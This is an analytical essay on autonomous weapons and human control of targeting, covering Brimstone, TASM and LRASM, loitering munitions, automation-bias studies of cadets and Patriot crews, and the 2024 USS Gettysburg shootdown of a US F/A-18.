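South Korea has installed sentry guns on its border with the North. In 2007 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported that one of them, Samsung's SGR-A1, had a fully automatic option, although a Samsung engineer told the magazine that a human should make the final decision to shoot. After unfavourable coverage around the world, a company spokesperson said in 2010 that the robots "cannot automatically fire".

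*Army of None* (Scharre, 2018), a history of autonomous weapons, tells this story and concludes that nobody can settle the matter without inspecting the gun. Samsung may have removed an automatic mode, left one switched off, or never built one. An earlier survey, *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015), found the same conflict between published sources.

The evidence of a redesign is a little better for a rival gun, the Super aEgis II. The usual account, which comes from the manufacturer, is that the first version could fire by itself and that the company added safeguards because customers feared a mistake. The manufacturer had good reason to sound careful. StrategyPage (2020) says a distant operator "normally" controls the gun and handles several at once. "Normally" allows for exceptions, and a buyer under threat may be able to remove a safeguard that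 another buyer requested.

Neither change seems to have resulted from an accident. South Korean troops did have trouble with a remotely controlled machine gun during a border incident in 2020, but only because it failed to fire.

### Brimstone and the school bus

Britain designed Brimstone, an air-launched missile, to destroy massed columns of tanks. The aircrew set a "kill box", an area in which the missile could attack, and fired. The missile's radar then found a vehicle inside the box and homed in on it without further input from the crew.

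The original Brimstone missile suited a war against the Soviet army but not the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Its radar could not easily distinguish a bus full of children from a pickup truck full of insurgents, according to Defense Media Network. New rules of engagement required a person to watch the target until impact, which made the original missile unusable.

Engineers added a laser seeker under an urgent order for Afghanistan, and the modified missile entered service in 2008. A person now points a laser at the chosen vehicle, and the missile homes in on the reflection. Against fast-moving targets, the radar takes over in the final stage. FlightGlobal had earlier described the new seeker as a "man-in-the-loop" function that would reduce targeting errors.

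Brimstone is the clearest case here of a redesign that moved the choice of target from a machine to a person. The redesign was also a precaution, because the rules kept crews from using the old mode where it was most likely to kill civilians.

The old mode remained available, however. According to Scharre, the manufacturer advertised that a software change could enable it. In a May 2013 test, one button press sent several Brimstones at a group of small boats. They destroyed three inside a kill box and left nearby neutral vessels undamaged. MBDA's *Brimstone datasheet* (2025) still lists simultaneous fire-and-forget attacks as one of three modes. So the rollback depends on each war's rules, and if Britain faced tank columns again, commanders could return to the original mode without building a new weapon.

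Scharre does not consider even the old mode fully autonomous, because Brimstone cannot wait in the air for a target. The pilot therefore has to know that enemy vehicles are in the box before firing. But Scharre adds that a drone with the same seeker and software would be fully autonomous if it could patrol the box.

### A missile "we just didn't want to fire"

The US Navy's Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM), in service from 1982 to 1994, flew towards the area where a Soviet ship was likely to be and searched in a winding pattern. According to the reference page *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, it listened for radar transmissions and used its own radar to lock on to a ship. No person approved the target. The Navy never fired a TASM in combat.

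TASM's weakness was that a ship could move while the missile was flying toward it. The missile flew at about 500 knots, or three-quarters of the speed of sound. The table shows how far a ship making 30 knots could travel during the missile's flight, and the area in which it might then be. It also shows the results at the same missile speed for 500 nautical miles and for the range of the Harpoon, an older, shorter-range missile.

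| Distance to the ship | Flight time | Distance the ship could move | Area to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 nautical miles (Harpoon) | 8 minutes | 4 nautical miles | 51 square nautical miles |
| 250 nautical miles | 30 minutes | 15 nautical miles | 707 square nautical miles |
| 500 nautical miles | 60 minutes | 30 nautical miles | 2,827 square nautical miles |

The area grows with the square of the distance, and so does the number of other ships likely to be in it. Any delay between sighting the ship and launching the missile makes the area even larger.

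Bryan McGrath, a retired naval officer who trained on TASM, told Scharre that the missile could not reliably distinguish warships from merchant ships. Commanders might have accepted that risk in an all-out war with the Soviet Union, but McGrath thought they were unlikely to approve a shot otherwise. He called TASM "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". He also did not want to waste an expensive missile on an area that might be empty. The U.S. Naval Institute likewise attributes TASM's short time in service to the difficulty of identifying and targeting ships several hundred miles away.

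The withdrawal had several causes, none of them an accident. The end of the Cold War probably also contributed, since it removed the one situation in which McGrath thought the risk might be acceptable.

### Did LRASM bring the Tomahawk's autonomy back?

After withdrawing TASM, the Navy relied on the shorter-range Harpoon. The Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) restored the lost range, reaching up to 500 nautical miles. *LRASM*, a programme page from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lists targets of 2018 for first use on bombers and 2019 for first use on Navy fighters.

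Descriptions of LRASM differ on whether it also restored the lost autonomy. DARPA (2013) called it "autonomous". Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, used the same word until a critical New York Times article in November 2014, then changed it to "semiautonomous" in several places and eventually dropped both terms. Scharre presumes that only the wording had changed.

A promotional video from Lockheed is more useful. In Scharre's summary, an engagement goes like this:

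1. A satellite finds a group of enemy ships, and a sailor launches missiles at one particular cruiser.
2. The missiles lose contact with their operators and steer around unexpected defences by themselves.
3. Near the target, one missile's sensors detect five objects. It rules out two that are too far from where the cruiser could be.
4. It compares the remaining three with the description of the cruiser and attacks the one that matches.

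Scharre concludes that a person chooses LRASM's target and the missile only finds it again, whereas TASM chose its own target. The US Navy's description in NAVAIR's *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)* supports this, saying that "semi-autonomous" guidance lets the missile find specific targets from less precise information.

The difference between LRASM and TASM is probably smaller in practice. McGrath would have wanted to know that a ship was there before firing a TASM too, so a person would normally have had a target in mind with either missile. If an enemy jams LRASM's communications, nobody can check its final choice. The main improvement is that LRASM can compare several ships with the one its operator selected, which makes searching a large area much less dangerous to merchant shipping.

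The Tomahawk case therefore looks like a pause of about 25 years. The Navy gave up long-range search when the missile could not tell ships apart, and resumed it when engineers thought they had solved that problem. The latest work extends both human and machine control. Keller reports in *Navy asks Lockheed Martin for artificial intelligence (AI) to double the range* that a new version of LRASM will have data links to satellites, drones and aircraft, and artificial intelligence to help it identify targets. The Tomahawk can again attack moving targets, Osborn (2025) reports in *Tomahawk missiles have been further modified to hit "moving-targets"*.

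### Munitions that wait for a target

McGrath most wanted a future missile to have a data link, so that operators could update it in flight. The same idea shaped the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a small American munition designed to search a wide area with a laser radar for tanks and other mobile targets. It was originally conceived to find and attack them without human approval.

Lockheed later added an operator to LOCAAS. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports a test in Florida in which the weapon flew more than 40 nautical miles in 15 minutes and reported the targets it identified. DefenceTalk describes a test in which an operator used a satellite link to redirect it from its planned mission to a moving vehicle. The Pentagon then cancelled the programme. Published accounts do not tie the decision to an accident, and LOCAAS had no wartime record because it never entered service.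 The operator's link may have addressed worries about autonomy, but it also made the weapon more useful against moving targets.

Israel kept both weapons that need a person to approve the target and weapons that don't. Its Harpy can circle over an area for more than two and a half hours, searching for enemy radars, and dives into one without a person approving that particular radar. An ordinary anti-radiation missile such as the American HARM flies for only about four and a half minutes, so its crew has to fire at a radar they already know about.

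The later Harop has a communications link that lets an operator pick the target directly. The link was probably added because the Harop attacks a wider range of targets than the Harpy. A radar can be identified by its transmissions, but most other targets do not transmit, so someone needs to identify them. No known accident prompted the change, and the Harpy stayed in service. Human approval has since become common in this class. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022), published by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for limits on such weapons, found that many of these munitions reportedly need an operator's approval to strike, and linked this to the number of civilians on the ground.

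Cheaper weapons may weaken one reason for restraint. Shield AI (2026) announced in May that the Pentagon had chosen its autonomy software for LUCAS, a low-cost attack drone meant to fly in large numbers. McGrath hesitated to fire a TASM into an empty sea partly because each missile was expensive and he had few of them. A commander with hundreds of cheap drones has less reason to worry about wasting one, but the drone could still hit the wrong target.

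Poor communications alone would not force such drones to choose their own targets. Scharre did the calculation for CODE, a DARPA programme on drones that hunt in groups and communicate over weak links of 50 kilobits a second. A recognisable snapshot of a vehicle takes 10 to 20 kilobytes, or 80 to 160 kilobits, so the link could carry one every two or three seconds. That is at least 20 a minute, probably too many for one person to examine carefully.

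## Does putting a person back in charge restore control?

An operator who receives 20 target pictures a minute can approve all of them without examining any. That operator is formally in charge of every shot, but a rollback protects friendly aircraft only if the operator can recognise and reject a wrong target.

Switching a weapon from automatic to semi-automatic mode is a smaller change than it sounds. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), the published version of Hawley's 1992 warning, reproduces Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, which runs from level one, where the person does everything, to level ten, where the computer ignores the person. Patriot's semi-automatic mode corresponds roughly to level five, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and its automatic mode to level six, where the operator has a limited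 time to veto the suggestion.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) treats the two arrangements as almost the same. In both, the person must make the same judgment from the same information, and the only difference is whether they must act to fire or to prevent firing. Requiring action to fire protects against a distracted crew, but not against an alert one that believes a false track, as the crew that shot down the Tornado probably did.

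### What supervision does to attention

Hawley and colleagues cite 1982 research on vigilance by Davies and Parasuraman, which found that even highly motivated people struggle to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little is happening on it. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues report in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (2019) that Patriot operators in a war zone typically work for 12 to 24 hours. Soldiers seldom keep such long watches at home, so units can't easily practise for them there. Designers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but operators can fill it in without thinking.

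People who have been watching a machine do a task notice abnormal events later, and take longer to respond, than people who have been doing it themselves. Hawley interprets General Vane's "one minute of panic" as a crew scrambling to regain situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. Over time, operators also lose the skills they no longer use. Semi-automatic mode does little about these problems if the computer still classifies and identifies every track, because the crew joins in only at the last step.

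Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. It causes errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, where a person follows the machine's wrong advice. In 1996 Mosier and Skitka observed that people who rely on automated decisions can become less attentive to information that contradicts those decisions.

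More accurate machines can make this worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more errors of this kind with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A software repair that removes most false tracks may therefore leave a crew less ready for the ones that remain.

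An operator's approval can become a formality when the machine has been right every time the operator can remember, nothing on the screen contradicts it, and checking takes seconds that the crew may not have. Refusing could also let a real missile through.

### The dangerous middle ground

Hawley takes this reasoning further. A highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew, he argues, is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever mode it is in. The argument runs as follows:

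1. The tasks that designers leave to people may not fit together, which makes it hard for operators to form a mental model of how the system works.
2. The computer handles ordinary cases well but is brittle, so the operator's judgment matters mainly in unusual ones.
3. Operators rarely see unusual cases, and simulators are poor at reproducing extreme ones.
4. When the computer makes a mistake, a crew that knows only the routine has no basis for overruling it. The computer has in effect made the decision.

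The US armed forces have long required "positive human control" of such weapons, but nobody has clearly defined it. In Hawley's experience, officials consider the requirement met by little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

Hawley borrows the phrase "dangerous middle ground" from the design writer Donald Norman to describe automation that is too unreliable to leave alone but automatic enough to make people poor supervisors. He expected air defence to stay in that middle ground for the foreseeable future. He calls the resulting mistakes "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that a system's own complexity makes inevitable.

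This judgment rests on long experience rather than measurement. The claim about de facto automation is too strong if taken literally, because an untrained crew that does nothing in semi-automatic mode still prevents a launch. The claim fits best when the computer displays a convincing false track and the crew responds as it has been drilled to.

Hawley has campaigned for better training, but by 2017 he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for a supervisor of a nearly autonomous weapon, and he thought reliable supervision was in many respects unreasonable to expect. If he is right, training can reduce wrongful shots but cannot justify relying on the crew as the main safeguard.

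### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

Kahn and colleagues ran what they describe as the first direct experiment on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. Everyone in the comparison group was aged 25 or under and had some university education.

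Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an adversary. An adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could keep their answer or switch. The experimenters described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as extensively tested or still in testing. They made the advice right or wrong at random.

| | Cadets | Public |
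|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice, without advice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the rounds analysed | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Switched when the adviser was "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched when the adviser was "still in testing" | 4.6% | 11.4% |

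The third row matters most for a weapon crew because it covers only rounds in which the AI was wrong. The 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public. The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to be misled, but the AI still led them to a wrong answer about one time in 12.

The cadets were also much better at the task. The public did little better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The estimates in the third row adjust for practice scores, and the gap remains. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military and AI training explains it but cannot prove this. The gap could also reflect who applies to West Point and who gets in, or the three years of rapid change in AI between the two surveys.

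The figures for rejecting correct advice, which suggest that both groups distrusted the AI far more often than they wrongly trusted it, are probably inflated. The totals are close to the number of easier rounds in which an AI gave any advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 45% is about 1,580), so they seem to include rounds in which the person already agreed with the AI and had nothing to reject.

The last two rows are more encouraging. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested, while the public hardly reacted to the difference. This suggests that people with some preparation can adjust their trust if someone tells them how reliable a machine is, but Patriot crews in 2003 did not get that information.

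### How close is this to a Patriot cabin?

| | Experiment | Patriot crew |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | 7 or 10 seconds | Under ten seconds to about a minute, in accounts of the Tornado |
| What the person sees | An aircraft | A track and a symbol |
| Evidence apart from the machine's advice | The aircraft's shape | Sometimes only the radar behind the label |
| Length of the session | About 12 minutes | 12 to 24 hours |
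| How often the machine is wrong | About half the time | Rarely |
| Who decides | One person | A crew linked to a battalion |
| Cost of a mistake | None | Lives, perhaps the crew's own |

The experiment resembles a real engagement only in its time pressure. Most of the differences make a wrong recommendation easier to reject in the experiment, so a tired crew with a single radar would probably do worse than the cadets. The stakes could improve or worsen the crew's decisions, since fear of killing a friendly pilot encourages care and fear of an incoming missile encourages haste.

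The experiment also tested only errors of commission, the kind a crew makes when it approves a false track in semi-automatic mode. Failing to stop a shot in automatic mode is closer to an error of omission.

In Army-sponsored interviews, Drzymala and colleagues asked 29 Patriot soldiers to rank eight problems by how much harm each could do to a mission, with eight as the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked worst, with an average of 6.9. Automation bias averaged 3.0, ahead of only having to do two jobs at once. Most of the soldiers said their training had stressed the consequences of automation bias so heavily that they would not simply go along with the computer.

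This could mean the Army's reforms had worked, but soldiers are not well placed to judge their own automation bias. Hawley had warned in 2007 that operators new to a system's functions often "don't know what they don't know", which makes questionnaires a weak test. The Army's technical experts on Patriot worried more about automation bias than other soldiers did, although the groups were too small for a proper statistical comparison. The interviews also linked the two problems, because an operator who doesn't understand how a fault or a setting affects the display has no reason to question what it shows.

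### How much of the decision belongs to the operator?

Douer and Meyer offer a way to put a number on a person's contribution. Their measure is:

Human share = H(X | Y) ÷ H(X)

X is the operator's choice to fire or not, Y is the machine's label, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The numerator is the uncertainty about the operator's choice that remains once the label is known. If the operator always does what the label suggests, no uncertainty remains and the share is zero.

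Suppose the computer labels one track in five as hostile, and the operator refuses to fire on one in ten of those and never fires at anything else. The uncertainty about whether the operator will fire on a given track is 0.680 bits, and 0.094 bits of it remain once the computer's label is known. The operator's share is therefore 14%.

In their model, the share falls below 20% when the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, and it approaches zero when the machine is three times as good, even though the person makes the final decision on every shot. The model assumes a rational operator who knows how reliable the machine is and has separate information, assumptions that favor the operator.

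The measure shows how much influence operators have, but not how good their judgment is. The operator in the example would score 14% even if the refusals were random. A low share may also be appropriate, because an operator whose machine performs much better than they do should follow it most of the time.

When the machine was three times as good as the person, the human share was under 10%, but it rose to between 40% and 50% if the two set very different thresholds for firing. This is useful for choosing who should approve shots. An Air Force officer who puts more weight on losing an aircraft than the people who set up Patriot did would refuse more of its recommendations, some of them wrongly.

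### When approval does more harm than good

People also make lethal mistakes that computers do little to cause, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that automation has improved safety in airliners and nuclear power plants, but they warn that it is brittle in unfamiliar situations.

The case against manual approval is clearest in a saturation attack. Hawley warns that such an attack could overwhelm operators who approve each shot, as well as those who supervise the machine too closely because they trust it too little. Whether manual approval does more good than harm depends on what share of the tracks are real. The table below uses the proportions of real and false tracks in the 2003 war and in the imagined attack with 900 missiles, and adds an operator who catches half of the false tracks and wrongly refuses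 to fire at 5% of the real missiles.

| Per 1,000 tracks labelled hostile | Proportions of 2003 | Heavy missile attack |
|---|---|---|
| False tracks | 182 | 2 |
| Real missiles | 818 | 998 |
| Wrongful shots prevented | 91 | 1 |
| Real missiles not engaged | 41 | 50 |

Both columns assume an equally skilled operator. In the 2003 war, approval prevents about two wrongful shots for every missile it lets past, while in the heavy attack it lets 50 missiles past for every wrongful shot it prevents, not counting the delay. The two assumed rates are only illustrative, but a commander who restores automatic mode when large missile raids begin may be making a sensible choice rather than just forgetting an old accident.

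Better design can also make supervision more effective. Hawley and colleagues cite a 1996 study in which people performed better when tasks could move between them and the machine as conditions changed than when the division of tasks was fixed. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that displays help most when they prompt operators to check a recommendation against other evidence. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

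### What it takes to reject a false track

An operator needs time to notice that something is wrong, look for other evidence and act on it. Against a ballistic missile, the operator may have less than ten seconds to do all of this. Commanders can do some of the work before a battle, for instance by working out which types of missile the enemy could fire.

The other evidence has to come from a source that does not share the computer's fault. Suppose two in 11 hostile tracks are false, as in 2003, and a distant radar is right 95% of the time. If that radar detects nothing, the chance that the track is false rises from 18% to 81%. If a second battery reports the same track but has picked up the same interference, as may have happened in the F/A-18 case, the chance stays at 18%.

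Expertise lets the operator see why a track looks odd. Drzymala and colleagues describe soldiers who may know which setting to change after a particular message but not what the change does to the system. They recommend teaching operators why the system behaves as it does instead of adding more procedures. Hawley similarly argues that rote drills produce operators who are brittle in the same way as the software, so both are likely to fail on the same unusual cases. The Army's training trial in one battalion after 2003 was meant to prevent this.

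That kind of knowledge takes years to build. The operators Drzymala and colleagues interviewed averaged 2.9 years' experience with Patriot, compared with 13 for the trainers. Soldiers said they learned much of what they knew by studying on their own during deployments. Keeping crews together longer would therefore probably help as much as a longer course.

Finally, the operator needs permission to doubt the system, which Patriot crews in 2003 did not have. Hawley contrasts their units with what Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe call high-reliability organisations, which keep performing well in complex and unpredictable conditions. Examples include air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks. Their staff practise "intelligent wariness", watching for small signs of trouble so they can stop an error before it grows.

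In 2017 Hawley judged that Patriot units still did not belong in this group. Joining it would be hard because people struggle to stay wary all the time, and because several of these organisations had to develop subcultures that often put them in conflict with their parent organisations. Submarine and carrier crews are good evidence that armed forces can sustain such caution, but they do not usually have to judge a computer's choice of target within seconds.

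### Which rollbacks supply these things?

| Measure | Time | Independent data | Expertise | Permission to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | Uses some | No | No | Partly, since doing nothing holds fire |
| Launchers on standby | Uses some | No | No | Partly, if everyone understands the order |
| Approval by a higher headquarters | Uses more | Yes, with good data links | Often | Yes |
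| Confirmation by a separate sensor | Uses some | Yes | No | Yes |
| Narrower criteria for labelling a track a missile | Saves some | No | No | No, but fewer false tracks need refusing |

Requiring approval from a headquarters offers the most control but is the slowest option. Confirmation by a separate sensor may be the best compromise for a battery with good communication links, because it gives the crew a specific reason to refuse. Narrower criteria leave the crew's job unchanged and give it fewer errors to catch, but the system may miss an unfamiliar weapon.

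None of these measures makes a crew more expert, although a headquarters may have more experienced people. Greater expertise takes training and changes in personnel policy. On their own, semi-automatic mode and standby mostly just require the crew to press a button before a launch. This helps prevent launches that nobody intended, but a crew that believes a false track will still fire.

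## Has friendly fire since 2022 led to new restrictions?

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired a missile at a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. About a minute later it fired at a second one. The first jet's two aviators ejected just before the missile hit, and the second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target.

The Navy's investigation attributes both shots to a decision by the ship's captain. Switching from automatic to semi-automatic mode would have made no difference, because a person was already approving the shots. The Navy published a heavily redacted version of the investigation in December 2025. By then it had repaired software, changed training and replaced the captain, but none of the remedies it has described reduces a captain's authority to fire.

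### How Gettysburg lost track of its own side

The cruiser Gettysburg ran air defence for the strike group led by the carrier Harry S. Truman. The group had come to fight the Houthis, a Yemeni movement that was attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea. Investigators found that Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the accident with the group, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). A shortage of refuelling ships had also cut a joint exercise from ten days to two.

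Air Force Times, TWZ and The Aviationist all draw on the 152-page report. Together they give this sequence:

1. About six hours before the accident, the carrier launched strikes on Yemen. Gettysburg had taken no part in the planning, and its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return.
2. An hour later the ship lost Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share positions and identities. The outage lasted about three hours.
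3. The Houthis struck back sooner than the crew expected, with drones and cruise missiles. Commanders moved some of the strike aircraft to defence, which surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, enough that he called his superiors.
4. The defending aircraft received orders to return to the carrier. Around the same time Gettysburg changed its watch and landed a helicopter, which meant reducing its main radar's coverage until shortly before the shots. The radar on the group's early-warning aircraft was also faulty.
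5. People on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. When two F/A-18s appeared on their screens as "unknown", they took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.
6. Gettysburg fired at both. The crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

The first pilot saw the launch and assumed the missile was going after a drone, until it turned towards the jet.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more technical explanation in the early 2025 Station HYPO essay *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote before the investigation came out and relied partly on unnamed sources, so details found only in his account deserve more caution.

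| What could have identified the jets | What went wrong | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Intermittent faults; the watch on duty did not know it had failed | Navy investigation |
| Link 16 | Noticeably worse for weeks, with repeated outages | Navy investigation |
| A separate network for sharing radar data | Out of action, which the ship had not reported | Eyer |
| The jet's own radar signals | An operator recognised them and sent a report by pressing a button, but it stuck in the computer | Eyer |
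| People on the carrier | At least one said over the radio that the jet was friendly, but did not insist | Eyer |

Eyer says the program that connects IFF to the rest of Aegis reached Gettysburg with faults that nobody had disclosed to the crew. IFF replies, the positions that aircraft report over Link 16, and reports from the operators who identify radar signals could all get stuck in it. The crew's three ways of recognising a friendly jet therefore depended on the same program, though they seemed separate. An operator who saw no friendly sign from any of them would naturally have felt more certain, much as the Patriot crews did in April 2003 when two batteries reported the same false missile.

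The investigation supports much of this. It found several kinds of IFF fault, including out-of-date replies on the display and IFF data that did not match data from the radar-sharing network. This mismatch casts some doubt on Eyer's claim that a working network would have removed any chance of the mistake, because the network might have given the crew a second picture that disagreed with the first.

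### When no reply looks like evidence

According to Eyer, Aegis automatically sends an encrypted IFF query before any missile launch and blocks the launch if the target returns the correct reply. Most of the automation in earlier accidents made a wrongful shot more likely, but this check stops crews from firing on friendly forces, as long as the reply gets through.

Eyer also says that a strike group under attack has to shoot at anything "not positively identified as friendly". The Army calls this "weapons free". Under such a rule, a lost IFF reply removes the automatic block and also makes the aircraft a permitted target.

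How much a missing reply should worry a crew depends on the state of the equipment. Suppose a contact is equally likely to be a returning jet or a missile, and a missile never replies:

- If IFF picks up 98% of friendly replies, silence reduces the chance that the contact is a jet from 50% to 2%.
- If IFF picks up only half of them, silence reduces it to 33%.

These percentages are invented, but they show why it mattered that the crew on watch did not know about the fault. Shooting after an unanswered query might be a reasonable risk when the equipment works, but when it is half broken, the same shot would hit a friendly jet one time in three.

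Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that the investigators criticised people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This is a slightly unusual kind of automation bias. In the Tornado case, a computer mislabelled the aircraft, whereas Gettysburg's screens showed "unknown" and the crew themselves decided the contact was a missile. They trusted that the system would have identified it if it were friendly.

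The investigation weakens lack of time as an excuse. It found that people across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The group was also under real attack. It had shot down two cruise missiles and two drones, a US official told TWZ (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*).

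In total, the group is known to have fired at six targets during the attack, two of which were its own jets. That share is higher than the 18% for Patriot in 2003, but it covers only one night and leaves out shots that missed. The Houthis tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times over the longer campaign, so the Navy's overall error rate must have been far lower.

### The admiral's veto

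Others besides Hodges could have prevented the accident. American strike groups use what the Navy calls command by negation. The ship in charge of air defence may fire without prior approval, but the admiral or the admiral's representative, the battle watch captain, can overrule it at any moment.

A lawyer on the group's staff noticed friendly symbols on what others had labelled an anti-ship missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the battle watch captain then went almost five minutes without ordering anyone to hold or cease fire. The second missile had launched about one minute after the first. The investigation also found that the admiral should have stopped the second shot.

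Under command by negation, as in automatic mode, a shot goes ahead unless someone objects. After the Gettysburg incident, the Navy could have reversed that default, as the US Air Force did for Patriot in April 2003. For example, it could have required ships to get the carrier's approval before firing at an unknown contact while aircraft were landing. The carrier's staff were well placed to know which aircraft were still in the air.

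Such a rule would take up some of the little time a ship has to respond to a sea-skimming missile, and a staff that needed five minutes to react to its own jets' distress calls might not have answered in time. Still, the rule would have applied only during short periods that the carrier schedules itself, so it would have been a fairly mild restriction compared with those of 2003.

The investigation placed the most blame on the captain, Hodges. It called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", but accepted that earlier decisions, some beyond Hodges's control, had left the captain with a poor grasp of the situation. TWZ and Air Force Times report that the Navy relieved Hodges in January 2025. Eyer describes the departure as a change of command rather than a dismissal for cause, and warns that the Navy tends to produce a "sacrificial captain" to avoid awkward questions about everyone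 else.

Eyer was partly wrong about that. When the fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, signed off on the report, he wrote that he himself had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the strike group. But the Navy blacked out the names and punishments of those involved, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone above the captain was punished.

### What the $55 million bought

A senior officer told reporters in December 2025 that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the accident fixing deficiencies in Aegis. The lost jet cost roughly $60 million, according to Business Insider. Another senior officer said the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and affected ships across the fleet.

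The sum covers Aegis deficiencies in general, and officials did not say how much of it was spent on IFF. More than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting, but officials did not say how many ships had the corrected software. They said the work was unfinished and that the Navy was "on a path" to clearing the backlog of faults.

If the repair works, the automatic block will again stop a ship's crew from launching at a jet that gives the correct IFF reply. This restricts firing in a sense, but it is the opposite of a rollback because it restores a machine's power to overrule a person. That seems sensible given the evidence from Gettysburg, where both the captain and the staff failed to catch the mistake. But crews may trust the repaired system even more and be just as unprepared for the next silent fault. Telling the watch promptly when IFF is unreliable would guard against this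 and take almost no effort.

The other published remedies focus on training people and sharing lessons. The Navy started 15 combat training initiatives, led by the centre that develops tactics for surface ships. It also set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to make sure future training includes lessons from accidents. The investigating admiral recommended sending the report to dozens of units.

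The new office addresses a weakness that Hawley had found in the Army, where no one could make schools and units correct faults in crew training. It is too early to know whether the office will do better, and the Navy's record gives some reason for doubt. In February 2025 the Truman collided with a merchant ship, and investigators compared the accident directly with two collisions in 2017 that killed 17 sailors. The Navy had promised to fix the poor training and exhaustion that led to the 2017 collisions. A senior official told Breaking Defense that the Navy had learned from them, but also that 18,000 positions at sea were unfilled.

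U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the accident to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group. It does not mention equipment, including IFF and Aegis, so it does not explain why the Navy was spending $55 million on software.

Members of the squadron's aircrew described the shootdown in accounts that ended up on social media. Investigators said the accounts leaked because the aircrew were upset at the lack of action to prevent a repeat.

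The Navy may have issued such a restriction without disclosing it. Much of the report is redacted, and a navy at war would normally keep secret an order about when ships may fire near a carrier's landing pattern. The Navy spent significant money on several changes because of this accident, but it has disclosed none that changed who or what decides to fire.

In February 2024, a German warship in the Red Sea mistakenly fired at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone, but the missiles never reached it because the ship's radar malfunctioned, according to Business Insider.

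### Patriot under heavy attack

Ukraine received its first Patriots in April 2023 and soon faced the kind of attack that automatic mode was meant for. On the night of 16 May, Russia fired 18 missiles at the country, mostly at Kyiv, within a short time and from several directions. They included air-launched ballistic missiles and slower cruise missiles, so the defenders faced targets with very different flight paths at once.

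American crews had a comparable test on 23 June 2025, when Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Udeid air base in Qatar. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the defence the largest single Patriot engagement in US history and said the crews had about two minutes to succeed or fail.

Some crews probably went back to automatic mode during such attacks, with good reason, but the numbers of missiles and interceptions don't show which mode a battery was in. A prepared crew can approve several shots in two minutes, though having so little time makes automatic fire attractive.

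Even a reliable report that a battery was "in automatic" would not show whether the setting covered aircraft or only ballistic missiles. Hawley's account of 2003 suggests that it could be limited to ballistic missiles. Automatic fire with that limit is much less dangerous to friendly pilots, provided the computer does not misclassify a jet as a ballistic missile.

Ukraine lost an F-16 on 26 August 2024, possibly to friendly fire, only weeks after showing its first F-16s in public. The pilot, Oleksii Mes, died while defending against a large Russian missile and drone attack. Mariana Bezuhla, a member of parliament, claimed that a Ukrainian Patriot had shot the jet down because units were not coordinating properly. On 30 August President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed the head of the air force, Mykola Oleshchuk, but did not give the crash as the reason.

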